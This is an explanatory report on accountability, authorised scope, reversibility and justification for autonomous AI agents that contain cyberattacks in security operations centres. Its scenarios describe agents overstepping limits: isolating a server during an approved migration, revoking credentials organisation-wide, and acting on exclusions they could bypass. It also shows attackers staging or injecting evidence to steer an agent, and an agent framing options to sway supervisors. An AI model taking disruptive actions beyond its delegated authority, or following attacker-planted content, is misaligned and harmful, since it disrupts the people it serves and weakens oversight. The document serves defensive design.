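# Accountability for autonomous AI decisions under adversarial conditions: justification, override and compliance

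## Automated security decisions and what accountability means

Many organisations now use software to investigate attacks on their computer networks, and some also let it respond. The software can disconnect a machine from the network, cancel a login or block traffic, sometimes before anyone has reviewed the case. A mistaken response can make a server as unreachable as an attack that takes it offline. Some of the evidence also comes from the attacker, who has some control over what the software can observe. In this setting, accountability means that an identifiable party must explain a decision to someone entitled to judge it, and can face consequences.

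### What a security operations centre does

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, together with its tools, that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American non-profit MITRE, advises every SOC to get a charter, a document signed by executives that sets out what the team is for and what it may do. The charter matters because a SOC has no power of its own to take down another department's server. The organisation delegates that power to the SOC, and any power the SOC gives to software comes from the same delegation.

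A security information and event management (SIEM) platform gathers logs in one place. Logs are the records that computers keep of logins, file changes, network connections and other activity. The platform compares them with rules and with a baseline of normal activity (Australian Cyber Security Centre, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms*, 2025). It raises an alert when something looks unusual.

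*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guidance of the US standards institute NIST, defines an incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or security policy. Nelson and colleagues note that an anomaly may well have a benign cause. Someone therefore has to investigate whether an alert reflects an incident. A false positive is an alert with no incident behind it, and a false negative is an incident that raises no alert.

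Security teams also receive far more alerts than they can handle. In a 2026 survey by the vendor Prophet Security, reported in Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026), respondents said that 28% of alerts are never investigated, and about 60% said that an alert they had missed or ignored later proved important. Prophet has a commercial interest in showing a large backlog. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, which has no such interest, also reports that teams prefer to collect too much data, that false positives pile up, and that tired analysts miss real attacks or get to them late.

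When the SOC believes an attack is under way, it tries to contain it with steps such as isolating a computer, revoking a login or halting an infected program. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting their security tools take some of these steps automatically. They also warn that deliberately delaying containment to watch an intruder can be dangerous, since the intruder may use the time to reach other systems. The interval between an intruder's first access and the move to a second system is called breakout time. Unnecessary containment stops other people's work, whereas an unnecessary alert wastes an analyst's time.

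### From fixed playbooks to agents

Even ordinary antivirus software can contain a threat automatically by quarantining a malicious file. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platforms automate longer responses, which may involve several tools at once. They run playbooks, which are written sequences of steps. For example, a playbook might disconnect a laptop and open a ticket when antivirus software reports known malware on it. The person who writes the playbook makes all the choices in advance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a poorly configured platform may still mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident, isolate the system and disrupt a service.

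Vendors of newer security tools complain that playbooks are too rigid. In an announcement carried by Help Net Security, *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*, the security company SentinelOne calls them "fixed decision trees that break the moment reality diverges from the script" and offers an AI agent as the alternative. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents as systems that are built around a large AI model and that plan, act through tools, check the result and plan again. Unlike a fixed rule, which checks one stream of data against a threshold, an agent can fetch more logs and widen the search to related users and machines before it acts.

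*Agentic AI for Cybersecurity* (Kojukhov and Bovshover, 2026) illustrates its proposed design with a login from an unusual place. A threshold rule either fires or does not. In the proposed design, agents suggest competing explanations (the user is travelling, or someone has stolen the account), consider the user's past behaviour, and weigh how much the explanations conflict before the system acts or passes the case to an analyst.

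According to *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026), the authority to make security decisions has shifted. Older automation executes an action that someone approved beforehand, while an agent chooses among several permissible responses. This makes failures harder to investigate. An investigator can trace a playbook's mistake to the step that ran and the person who wrote it. With an agent, the investigator can find the set of permitted actions, but no person chose among them.

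### What is in use in late 2026

Estimates of how widely SOCs use AI agents vary, and most come from sources with a commercial interest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports a poll by the vendor Strike48 of 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US, in which 74% had agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May. Yet Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, reported in October that research by the vendor Flashpoint found only 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI. Agents are a kind of AI, so the two figures cannot both be true of the same population. Strike48 polled only organisations with at least 200 employees and a security operations function, which may explain some of the gap. The vagueness of "deployed" may explain more of it.

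In the same Strike48 survey, 47% of teams have people carry out the actions themselves or approve them first, 23% let agents act within defined boundaries, and 30% allow high or full autonomy. That last figure seems at odds with Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), who write in *SecODD* that fully unattended cyber defence is not yet ordinary practice, and with Yazdinejad and colleagues, who call fully agentic systems largely conceptual or early-stage.

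Part of the disagreement is probably about which tasks the agent performs autonomously. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos told PCQuest that automated functions review, resolve and close more than half of the cases in its managed service. Closing a case doesn't change the customer's network, and the danger is a missed attack. Some vendors have also automated containment, which is a bigger step. Bugal said that certain protective measures, such as stopping a user from opening further sessions, can begin before the investigation is complete. SentinelOne, which says its agent performs more than 8,500 critical investigations a day, now lets the agent execute responses within limits that each customer sets. It seems safe to conclude that large vendors routinely investigate without a person and that containment without a person is in use, but these figures don't show how common such containment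 is.

### Accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European government that writers on algorithms have since widely adopted, gives a checkable definition of a word that people often use for almost anything good about an institution. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, good or bad. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, an auditor, a court, a regulator or a professional body. If any of these elements is missing, the relationship is not accountability. An organisation that publishes an account of its choosing to no particular audience does not meet the definition, because it owes nothing to a forum. If an organisation answers a forum's questions but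 faces no possible consequences, Bovens calls this a "non-committal provision of information".

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds the standards against which the forum judges, which Bovens leaves mostly implicit. SOCs often lack such standards. A team may be able to show exactly what its agent did but have no agreed view of what level of confidence the agent's decision required.

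Bovens argues that transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because open information does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any specific forum. *Accountability Capture* (2025), a paper on record-keeping around algorithms, applies his model and concludes that records support accountability where they help someone to give an account to a forum. Even extensive logs of agent activity do not support accountability if nobody has the right or the means to question them.

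Accountability also differs from blame. Some writing ties accountability to answerability for blameworthy action, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) discusses where that idea and Bovens's social relation meet. But a forum in Bovens's sense may approve of what was done. If an agent isolated a healthy server, the forum can examine the evidence available at that minute and find the action reasonable. The organisation has then been fully accountable for a mistake that was nobody's fault. Bovens also separates accountability from control, which is the wider notion and includes orders and rules issued beforehand. An operator with a stop button has control, but accountability begins when someone entitled to ask wants to know why the operator did or did not press it.

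An agent can print reasons for its decisions, but it cannot be the accountable actor, because no forum can fine it or damage its career. *Follow the Norm* (2026), a study of the reasons that models give, notes that AI systems are not persons with moral standing, although their human-like manner encourages users to treat them as accountable. The agent's printed reasons are evidence, and a person or organisation owes the account, starting with the deployer (the organisation that put the system to use).

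Finding the right party is still hard because so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for it, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Kang and colleagues list the parties who might have to answer when an automated defence goes wrong: the deployer, the SOC supervisor, the AI vendor, the playbook's supplier, the outside security contractor, and the cloud and identity providers. A regulator, an auditor and a customer will also ask about the same outage, apply different standards and perhaps reach different verdicts.

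### Evidence that an opponent can shape

Any detector makes errors because sensors fail, clocks drift, and staff do unusual things at odd hours. This ordinary noise is manageable because it does not respond to the detector, so an error rate that the SOC measured last month is a fair guide to next month's.

Adversarial uncertainty is uncertainty about a situation in which an opponent produces or manipulates part of the evidence. Suppose two sensors each raise a false alarm on one day in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day about once in ten thousand days, so a rule that waits for both alarms is cautious. But an opponent who can trigger both sensors can make them wrong together on any day they choose, so the rule no longer offers that protection, even though the error rate was measured accurately.

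Attackers are known to use this power to hide. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes intruders who delete or alter logs to cover their tracks, and others who use only the legitimate tools already on a system, so that their activity looks like administration. Intruders who log in with stolen passwords similarly look like legitimate users.

A less familiar tactic is to stage an attack so that the defence harms its owner. In one scenario from Kang and colleagues, maintenance throws a clock out of step, a wave of one-time login codes fails, and an agent mistakes the failures for an attack on passwords and revokes credentials across the whole organisation. The clock error is an accident, but someone with a list of stolen passwords could cause a similar wave of failures on purpose and lock out every employee without breaking into anything. More aggressive defences are easier to exploit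 in this way, which is one reason "when in doubt, contain" is a worse rule than it sounds.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation distinguish three kinds of human involvement. With a person in the loop, the system proposes an action and waits for someone to approve it. With a person on the loop, the system acts by itself while someone supervises and can interrupt or reverse the action. With the person out of the loop, people set limits beforehand but do not approve individual actions, which is how Yazdinejad and colleagues describe agentic defence.

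The level of human supervision depends more on the action than on the product. The same agent may quarantine a laptop by itself but wait for consent before it acts on a payment server. If an action takes milliseconds and the supervisor needs several minutes to read the screen, the supervisor is only nominally on the loop and can at best undo the action afterwards.

### The migration mistaken for ransomware

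Kang and colleagues also constructed a scenario that combines most of these difficulties. An agent authorized to contain threats on its own detects mass renaming of files on a critical application server. Ransomware, which encrypts files and holds them for payment, often causes this pattern. The agent isolates the server from the network, ends the open sessions and freezes the service account, the login the application uses to access other systems. The renaming was an approved bulk migration, and the agent's response takes down a service that customers depend on.

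On the renaming alone, nobody could have told the migration from real ransomware, or from an intruder who renames files precisely to make the agent pull the server offline. An investigator who arrives the next morning would want to know:

1. Was this action, on this server and at that hour, inside the agent's authorised scope, meaning the set of actions, assets, times and data for which it could act without asking?
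2. What evidence did the agent have at that moment, and was it good enough for an action this disruptive?
3. Does a record of the decision survive, and could an intruder, or the agent, have altered it?
4. Who could have stopped the action, and how quickly could anyone reverse it?
5. Did that person have the time, knowledge and power to step in, or only the job title?
6. Had it been ransomware, what would waiting for a person have cost?
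7. Which laws, standards and internal rules applied, and whom did the organisation have to notify?
8. Which of the deployer, the vendor and the other suppliers has to answer for the outage, and who pays for it?

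## Setting in advance what a system may do without asking

Whether an action was within an agent's authorised scope is a separate question from whether the agent could take it and whether the action was right. People easily confuse the three, because an agent with working credentials and a good record seems to have permission.

### Authority, ability and correctness

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can technically do, the role its instructions describe, and the authority its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) has declared. A research agent may be able to write a valid order to a stockbroker even though its authority excludes placing orders. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) likewise treats competence and authority as different faculties. Its example of authority is a police officer's power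 of arrest, which a bystander does not gain by running faster than the officer and correctly identifying the thief.

Whether an action was authorised is a separate question from whether it was correct. Suppose a SOC lets its agent isolate office laptops but not payment servers. If the agent isolates a laptop because of a false malware alert, the action is authorised but wrong. If it isolates a payment server on which an intruder was active, the action is right but unauthorised. In the laptop case, a forum would examine the evidence and ask whether the SOC had required too little of it before isolation. In the payment case, it would still want to know how the agent was able to act at all. Whoever excluded payment servers had presumably weighed the harm an outage would cause, and an agent that can bypass the exclusion could also isolate a payment server when there is no intruder.

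An organisation can accept in advance that a system will make some mistakes when taking authorised actions. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at Dariel, told IT-Online that business leaders should decide which processes can tolerate an agent acting immediately, accepting that perhaps one or two percent of those actions will be false positives that someone has to reverse by hand. This acceptance does not extend to actions outside the authorised scope.

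Since an agent's scope comes from delegation, people should not be able to give it more power than they hold themselves. *Automated response actions*, a product documentation page from the security vendor Elastic, describes a rule that follows this principle. Anyone who sets up automatic isolation of computers must personally hold the isolation privilege. The scope also needs enforcement. Slankamenac gives the example of a prompt instruction not to disable a privileged account without approval. The agent will probably obey, but the instruction is weak protection when the agent reads emails and logs that an attacker may have written. Slankamenac would withhold the permission itself unless the workflow includes an approval step.

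### The scope as a set of combinations

Kang and colleagues adapted their definition of scope from self-driving cars. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as types of road and weather, in which it may drive itself. Their framework, SecODD, applies the idea to automated defence and uses four dimensions: asset classes (A), time windows (T), levels of data sensitivity (D) and permitted responses (P). In symbols, the scope is

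ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P.

The scope is the set of combinations of asset class, time window, sensitivity level and response in which the agent may act without asking. A SOC that distinguishes five asset classes, three kinds of time window, three levels of sensitivity and six responses must decide on 270 combinations. It can then permit the agent to isolate a test server at noon but not during a migration, which a plain list of permitted actions cannot express.

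Kang and colleagues illustrate the definition with the declaration of an imagined company's SOC. The declaration refers to tenants, the separate spaces that different organisations occupy in a shared cloud service.

| Dimension | Authorised | Forbidden | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Non-production computers; sandboxed identities | Production identity roles; customer-facing services | May isolate or revoke in the authorised group; needs two approvals in the forbidden group |
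| Times | Supervised normal operation; approved low-change windows | Maintenance, migration, deployment and change-freeze windows | Goes back to proposing actions when information about planned changes is missing or stale |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets | Needs explicit prior authorisation for sessions that touch sensitive data |
| Responses | Observe, alert, throttle, isolate one computer | Revoke credentials across a tenant; change policy across tenants | Loses its standing under the framework's due-care conditions if it attempts a forbidden response |

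The table is less precise than the formal definition. For example, a production payroll server that customers never see appears in neither column. Under the definition, the agent may not touch it, because the scope contains only what someone has put there. A SOC that reads the table as a list of bans would conclude that the agent may touch it, so a declaration should state whether the agent may act on anything unlisted.

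A fixed scope would also stop the agent from isolating a production server while ransomware was spreading through it. Kang and colleagues therefore add a rule, Φ(ω, c), that can admit a combination ω when the observable context c justifies it. The context includes the severity of the incident, how much the SOC currently trusts its software suppliers, and how recent an attestation is, meaning a signed proof that a system is in a known condition. In their example, a high-severity sign of ransomware together with a recent attestation may temporarily allow the agent to isolate a production asset.

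An opponent would look most closely at the rule for widening the agent's authority. An intruder who renames files to get a server taken offline would also supply the evidence that triggers the rule. A fresh attestation helps only if it bears on whether the renaming is hostile, and Kang and colleagues don't specify what it must prove. The rule is safer when it depends on something the attacker can't produce, such as a supervisor's declaration of an emergency.

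In the migration case, Kang and colleagues judge after the fact that the agent acted outside its scope, although they also stipulate that the declared scope did not record the migration window. These statements are consistent only if an agent is out of scope whenever it lacks information about planned changes, as the example table provides. The SOC's failure, then, was to let an agent that could not see the change calendar keep its full authority. Kang and colleagues recommend that such an agent be limited to proposing actions, and that it need two independent signs of ransomware before containment, though an opponent may be able to produce both.

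### Control states and tiers of duty

The scope settles which actions are open to the agent. The control state settles how much authority it has at a given moment. SecODD has four:

- **Advisory:** the agent proposes and a person ratifies, as when a playbook waits for an analyst's sign-off.
- **Reversible automated:** the agent acts alone, provided that someone can roll the action back within a set time. An example is quarantining one computer for a few minutes.
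- **High-impact automated:** the agent takes a more serious step that people authorised beforehand, and they must review it afterwards. An example is freezing the service account of a critical application.
- **Halt:** the agent stops, and its authority shrinks to the minimum that is safe.

Alarms, human overrides and failed integrity checks on software updates all move the system from one state to another, so its authority can shrink during an incident without anyone rewriting the scope. Under SecODD, a SOC also suspends the agent's power to act after repeated false positives on the same class of critical asset or after a failed rollback rehearsal. After a failed rehearsal, the suspension lasts until a new test succeeds. Kang and colleagues also assign each state an intervention probability, the chance that a qualified person can override the agent in time.

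The framework sets three tiers of duty, one for each active state. Ordinary AI governance is enough for a purely advisory system. An organisation whose system takes reversible action must assess the risks, keep logs, and have working override, rollback and safety-update controls. High-impact automation also requires formal authorisation, independent validation, financial responsibility for damage, reporting to a registry and full compliance with the framework's due-care conditions. Even in this tier, two people must approve any action that affects identities, customer-facing assets or policy across tenants.

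The boundary between the tiers is less firm than this suggests. In the migration case, the agent froze the service account of a critical application server, which is Kang and colleagues' own example of a high-impact action. Yet they place the case in the reversible tier, which requires no independent validation of the system. They are right if the test is whether someone can unfreeze the account, but the freeze had a high impact while it lasted. They also have not tested the framework in a working SOC, only on this scenario and the mass lockout, with thresholds that operators are free to change.

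### Rules of engagement and the safe-action catalogue

*REGARD* (Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier prototype, borrows the military idea of rules of engagement. It sits between the software that plans a response and the software that executes it. A domain expert writes rules that specify which actions the system may perform automatically, which need a person's confirmation and which it must never perform. REGARD refuses any action that matches no rule. Panigrahi and colleagues concede that this default burdens the expert, who has to write and maintain a rule for every possible action.

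When two rules conflict, the stricter one applies. For example, a ban on deleting anything under the folder "/users" overrides a permission to delete under "/users/admin". This is cautious, but it means the expert cannot write a general ban with an exception and has to list the permitted cases one by one.

The middle category is poorly supported in practice. The rule syntax offers allow, deny, and allow with a log entry, but no value for asking someone, which Panigrahi and colleagues leave to a web interface. The rules also have no field for time or data sensitivity, so without custom code, a permission that made sense at noon still holds during that night's migration. The two case studies are weak evidence for the rules, because every rule in them is a denial and REGARD would have refused the same requests without any rules.

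Industrial sites have a stronger reason to spell out each action, because blocking a suspicious flow of data may halt production. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a safe-action catalogue, written before deployment. Each entry states the assets the action touches, its benefit, its operational side effect, the approval it needs, its maximum duration, its rollback procedure and the audit fields. "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" is specific enough to include, but "Block suspicious traffic" does not qualify until someone specifies the protocol, endpoints, duration and approval path.

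Neither SecODD's scope nor REGARD's rules include a maximum duration, which may be the most useful field in the catalogue. If an isolation lapses after half an hour, no analyst has to remember to lift it at the end of a shift.

The catalogue comes with a safety shield, a program that checks each proposed action against hard constraints, such as bans on actively scanning fragile controllers and on delaying control traffic beyond a threshold. If an action violates a constraint, the system carries out a designated fallback instead, such as changing nothing. Because the shield is separate from the model that proposes the actions, an error in the model doesn't disable it. In a simulation of 1,000 attacks on a small factory, 24.7% reached the physical process with fixed defences and 3.3% with Ghanem's system. However, all four strategies in the comparison obeyed the same constraints, so the result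 doesn't show how much protection was lost by imposing them.

### Why reversibility is the usual dividing line

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists five properties that should determine how much autonomy an action gets: its consequence, its reversibility, its urgency, whether something independent can verify it, and whether an adversary can shape its inputs. Ghanem ranks reversibility highest because it "converts an error into a cost". If an agent wrongly isolates a laptop, a few people lose some working time, which an organisation can budget for, and a person can review the decision afterwards instead of before.

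Slankamenac would also narrow an agent's authority as its actions become harder to reverse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action by reversibility and consequence. They range from reading records, through drafting documents for a person, to moving funds and filing regulatory reports, which nobody can undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes reversibility, which is a property of the action, from the need for approval, which is a design choice. Requiring managers to approve a deletion, for example, does not make it reversible.

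Undoing an action is harder to define than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. An action is exactly restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent can write that state back without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file and someone else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original file but erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test. Similarly, restoring yesterday's firewall configuration in a SOC may discard a rule that an engineer added this morning.

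Judgements about reversibility also vary. Sufi, with an AI's suggestions, rated 148 tools that their own draft registry had already classified. The new ratings matched the registry for 75 tools and were more severe for 67. One reviewer with AI help can't establish which labels are correct, but the disagreement suggests that a SOC can't simply look at an action and know whether it is reversible.

The two schemes classify containment differently. Waghmare and Sufi say the agent should ask every time before an action that is hard to recover from, and they include changes to access, credentials and availability in that class. Isolating a computer changes its availability, and revoking a login changes access. In SecODD, isolating one computer is the standard example of a reversible action. A SOC that followed Waghmare and Sufi would have to ask before almost any containment, while one that followed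 SecODD could automate much of it. The difference depends on whether "restored" refers to the network connection, which can come back in seconds, or to the hour during which nobody could use the machine.

Suppose a hospital's agent suspects ransomware and isolates the server that holds medication records. Reconnecting it takes one command, but in the forty minutes before anyone gives that command, a doctor prescribes a drug without seeing that the patient is allergic to it. Reconnecting the server does nothing for that patient. Under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, the action was never fully restorable, because someone had acted on the changed state. But if the ransomware was real, leaving the server connected could also have permanently harmed patients, so reversibility can't settle which option to choose.

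Ghanem's rule allows an agent to isolate a production computer by itself if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it. That test isn't enough for the medication server, because it shows only that the server will come back. The further requirement that the action's consequences be bounded would prevent the agent from isolating this server by itself. To apply that requirement, the hospital's SOC needs help from people who know what depends on the server and how long a ward can work from paper.

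Reversible actions can also add up to a harm that is not reversible. If an agent wrongly isolates 400 laptops, and a technician needs ten minutes to check and reconnect each one, the repair takes about 67 hours of work. If an agent revokes administrators' logins one at a time, any remaining administrator can undo each revocation until the agent revokes the last login.

A rule that checks one action at a time will miss harm caused by several actions together. Kang and colleagues note that the agent in their mass-lockout scenario had no limit on how much it could affect. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called Bounded Agents, which keeps a history and a budget for each session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions.

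Some evidence suggests that tracking the sequence of an agent's calls helps. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs against a rule that treats any call able to send data outside as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. The rule would have stopped for approval at all 29 attack actions they could trace, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it added only nine approval requests, for a total of 1,904. The whole gain depended on treating web page reads as a possible way for data to leak, and the attacks were not containment errors, so the numbers don't transfer directly to a SOC.

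### The gap between check and execution

Even a well-drawn scope has to be checked slightly before the system acts, and conditions can change in between. Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may write to a file if nobody has locked the file and the storage quota is not full. The policy checker finds the file unlocked and records "allow". Another agent then locks the file, but the first agent still writes to it because the recorded answer permits it. A more sophisticated policy would not have prevented this, because the answer was correct for the state the checker examined.

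Fernandez calls a system "split" if it decides and acts in separate steps, and "atomic" if it does both in one indivisible step. The theorem is that any split system can perform an action that is impermissible at the moment of execution, while an atomic system cannot. The proof constructs a sequence of events in which the action is permissible when the system decides on it, but an outside event makes it impermissible before the system executes it.

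The construction assumes that permission depends on something outside events can change, that the system cannot prevent, delay or reorder those events, that the checker cannot foresee them, and that they may arrive at the worst possible moment. Much of the result follows from these assumptions. If nothing else can act between check and execution, the gap disappears, and if outside events arrive at random, the system fails only some of the time. Worst-case timing is unrealistic in most settings, but less so in a SOC, where an intruder may be trying to arrange it.

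Checking again just before acting shortens the gap between the check and the action, but they remain separate steps. Locks and database transactions can close the gap, and Fernandez counts them as ways of building an atomic system. Sending the case to a supervisor moves the gap to the time spent waiting for an answer. Suppose an agent asks permission to isolate a server at 02:04, a migration begins at 02:08, and the supervisor, still looking at the original screen, approves at 02:10. The approval is for a situation that no longer exists. When the answer arrives, the system therefore has to evaluate the action again and, if it is still allowed, carry it out in the same step.

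REGARD is split because it evaluates an action and then passes it to another component. Fernandez classifies ordinary role-based permissions and the permission system of Amazon's cloud as split, and only Fernandez's own protocol as fully atomic. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes the same kind of split in agents built on language models, which mix reasoning with calls to tools.

Atomic checks prevent only some containment errors. They leave no gap between checking and acting, but a check against an outdated change calendar can still give the wrong answer. Some relevant facts, such as whether a ward is relying on a server, are not in any database that a program could lock. A SOC can reasonably make the check atomic for facts it holds, such as the agent's current control state or the number of machines already isolated, and rely on short containment periods and tested rollback for the rest.

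### Attacks that nobody foresaw

All these designs list responses, assets and times rather than attacks, so they can cover attacks that nobody foresaw. A new kind of intrusion often calls for a familiar response, such as isolating the machine or revoking the login, and the scope covers that response whatever prompted it. The lists fall short where the right response is itself new, or where the attack reaches an asset that the scope leaves out.

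The designs all handle those cases cautiously, but in different ways. Waghmare and Sufi treat an unrecognised call as irreversible, so the agent has to ask. SecODD returns the agent to its advisory state when it lacks information about planned changes. REGARD denies the action. Asking is better than denying because a request reaches someone who can respond, while a refusal that nobody sees leaves the attack running.

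Asking for approval takes time, and an attacker can exploit the delay by deliberately behaving unusually so that the system has to ask. Ghanem accepts that the system may not take an action outside its limits, even when the action can't wait for approval. A SOC can limit the damage by authorising a small emergency response in advance, such as slowing one machine's connections for ten minutes while a person looks at the case.

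The agent also has some influence over the decision when it asks for approval. In *Towards Selection as Power*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) point out that limits on actions do not govern which options an agent generates or how it presents them. A supervisor offered only a choice between isolating the server and letting ransomware spread may never consider slowing the server's connections.

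## What counts as a justification for an automated action

An agent can stay within its authorised scope and still isolate a laptop for a bad reason. A forum reviewing the case will want a justification, which consists of the reasons and evidence, available when the system acted, that make the action acceptable under a stated standard.

### What a justification has to show

The justification for a containment action has to show that the evidence was strong enough, that the likely harm of the action was proportionate to the harm it could prevent, and that the agent had the authority to act and had considered the alternatives. These are usually to wait, gather more evidence or ask a person.

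These requirements depend on one another. An alert that justifies half an hour of extra logging may not justify taking a payment server offline, because the second action does more damage if the alert is false. The SOC therefore has to write down how much evidence each kind of action needs. Otherwise the forum will judge by hindsight, which can make a justified action look wrong or an unjustified one look right.

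Suppose an agent isolates an accountant's laptop because the accountant logged in at 3 a.m., although the SOC's records show that accountants do this at the end of every quarter. The laptop turns out to contain an intruder's remote-access program, and the isolation stops a theft, but the agent had no justification for it. If the SOC counts the case as a success and keeps the rule, the agent will isolate the laptop of every accountant who logs in at that hour at the end of the next quarter.

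Suppose an agent sees a program encrypting files on a server. A second sensor confirms it, the change calendar lists no maintenance, and the server's owner doesn't answer a call. The agent isolates the server for thirty minutes. But the encryption was a planned job, and an intruder using an administrator's stolen login had deleted its calendar entry to make it look like ransomware. The agent had a justification for isolating the server, even though this interrupted legitimate work, as the intruder wanted. The forum may still fault the SOC. If the SOC knew that any administrator could edit the calendar, it shouldn't have counted an empty calendar as strong evidence.

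An explanation differs from a justification. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as an account of why and how a model produced an output, and calls it faithful if it correctly describes the causes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. When Google's Gemma model described a short program, it gave a function's output range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. Renaming the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. The names had misled the model, which is a well-tested explanation of its answer but does not justify it.

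An automated action can also be justified without an explanation. The SOC may be unable to explain why a neural network flagged a file, but if the file's digital fingerprint matches known malware, the SOC has a good reason to quarantine it.

### Why "the detector fired" is not enough

Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events, and one event in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 events, the detector catches 99 of the 100 attacks and also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless events. Of its 1,098 alerts, 99 are real attacks, or about 9%.

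Even if a detector flags 99% of attacks, the chance that an alert is an attack can be much lower. Many people confuse these two probabilities, and they can misread confidence scores in the same way. If a detector's scores are calibrated, 90% of the events it scores at 90% are attacks, but only for the mix of events used to check the calibration. On a network where attacks are much rarer, the same scores are too high.

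*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) reports that SOC analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction correspond to confirmed compromises.

A 9% chance of an attack can still justify some actions. If ignoring a real attack would do more than about ten times as much harm as isolating a machine by mistake, isolating it is better on average than doing nothing. But doing nothing is seldom the only alternative, and looking for more evidence often takes little effort. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a tool that watches AI agents, similarly treats a flag as a sign that the agent's actions need review, not as proof that the agent disobeyed its instructions.

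The 1% false-alarm rate holds only while nobody is deliberately triggering false alarms. The table shows how the results for the same 100,000 events change when an opponent does this, and when a second detector with the same error rates must also fire.

| Situation | Real attacks flagged | Harmless events flagged | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 99 | 999 | 9% |
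| One detector, and an opponent stages 9,000 false alarms | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two detectors with independent errors | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Two detectors that always err together | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Two detectors with independent errors, and an opponent stages 9,000 false alarms on both | 98 | 9,010 | 1% |

Staged alarms suggest that somebody hostile is active on the network, but they are nearly worthless for deciding whether the SOC should isolate a particular server.

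As the table's last row suggests, the number of sources that agree matters less than what an attacker would have to control to forge them all. If two detectors read the same log, an intruder who edits the log defeats both. An intruder would need two quite different kinds of access to fake both a network sensor's readings and a server owner's answer over the phone.

### Choosing between acting and finding out more

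A fixed playbook has no step for determining whether there is too little information. Kojukhov and Bovshover's framework, proposed in February 2026, adds one. Its detection agents pick out weak signals, its hypothesis agents maintain competing explanations, and its context agents add information about the business, the timing and known threats. Explainability agents present the reasoning so that an analyst can inspect it, and governance agents apply policy, legal and ethical limits.

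A sixth kind of agent carries out what Kojukhov and Bovshover call meta-cognitive judgement. They define this as the system's ability to decide whether, when and under what authority it should act, given its uncertainty, disagreement among its agents, the operational risk and accountability requirements. The judgement agents check how uncertain the other agents are, whether their confidence levels agree, whether the context is complete, and whether the explanation is good enough for the governance rules. They don't look for attacks themselves. The system then acts, escalates the case to a person, defers the decision or refines the evidence. For the unusual login, it might refine the evidence by looking for a travel booking.

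This definition covers much of what a justification needs, because it requires the system to consider the alternatives before acting. But it lists what to weigh without giving weights or thresholds, so two SOCs could both follow it and require very different amounts of evidence before isolating a server.

Kojukhov and Bovshover tested the idea on two public network traffic datasets, CICIDS2017 and NSL-KDD. They simulated five detectors that each reported a probability and a confidence level. They degraded the evidence by removing some inputs, making detectors contradict one another, delaying observations, and altering the data to imitate an attacker's evasion. They compared their framework with a fixed playbook-style pipeline and a single machine-learning classifier.

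On clean data, the fixed pipeline, the single model and the framework performed about equally. At 30% noise, the pipeline's accuracy fell from about 0.93 to 0.61 and the single model's was about 0.74, while the framework's stayed above 0.84. The pipeline acted immediately in about 82% of cases, while the framework divided its decisions among all four options. Removing the judgement step lowered accuracy and increased false positives.

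The evidence for the framework is thin. The five simulated detectors don't correspond to its six roles, so the test mainly shows that several weighted detectors withstand noise better than one classifier or a fixed rule. The data are also old. NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of a late-1990s collection, and CICIDS2017 dates from 2017. The test adds increasingly strong noise but doesn't simulate a human opponent searching for the system's weakest point.

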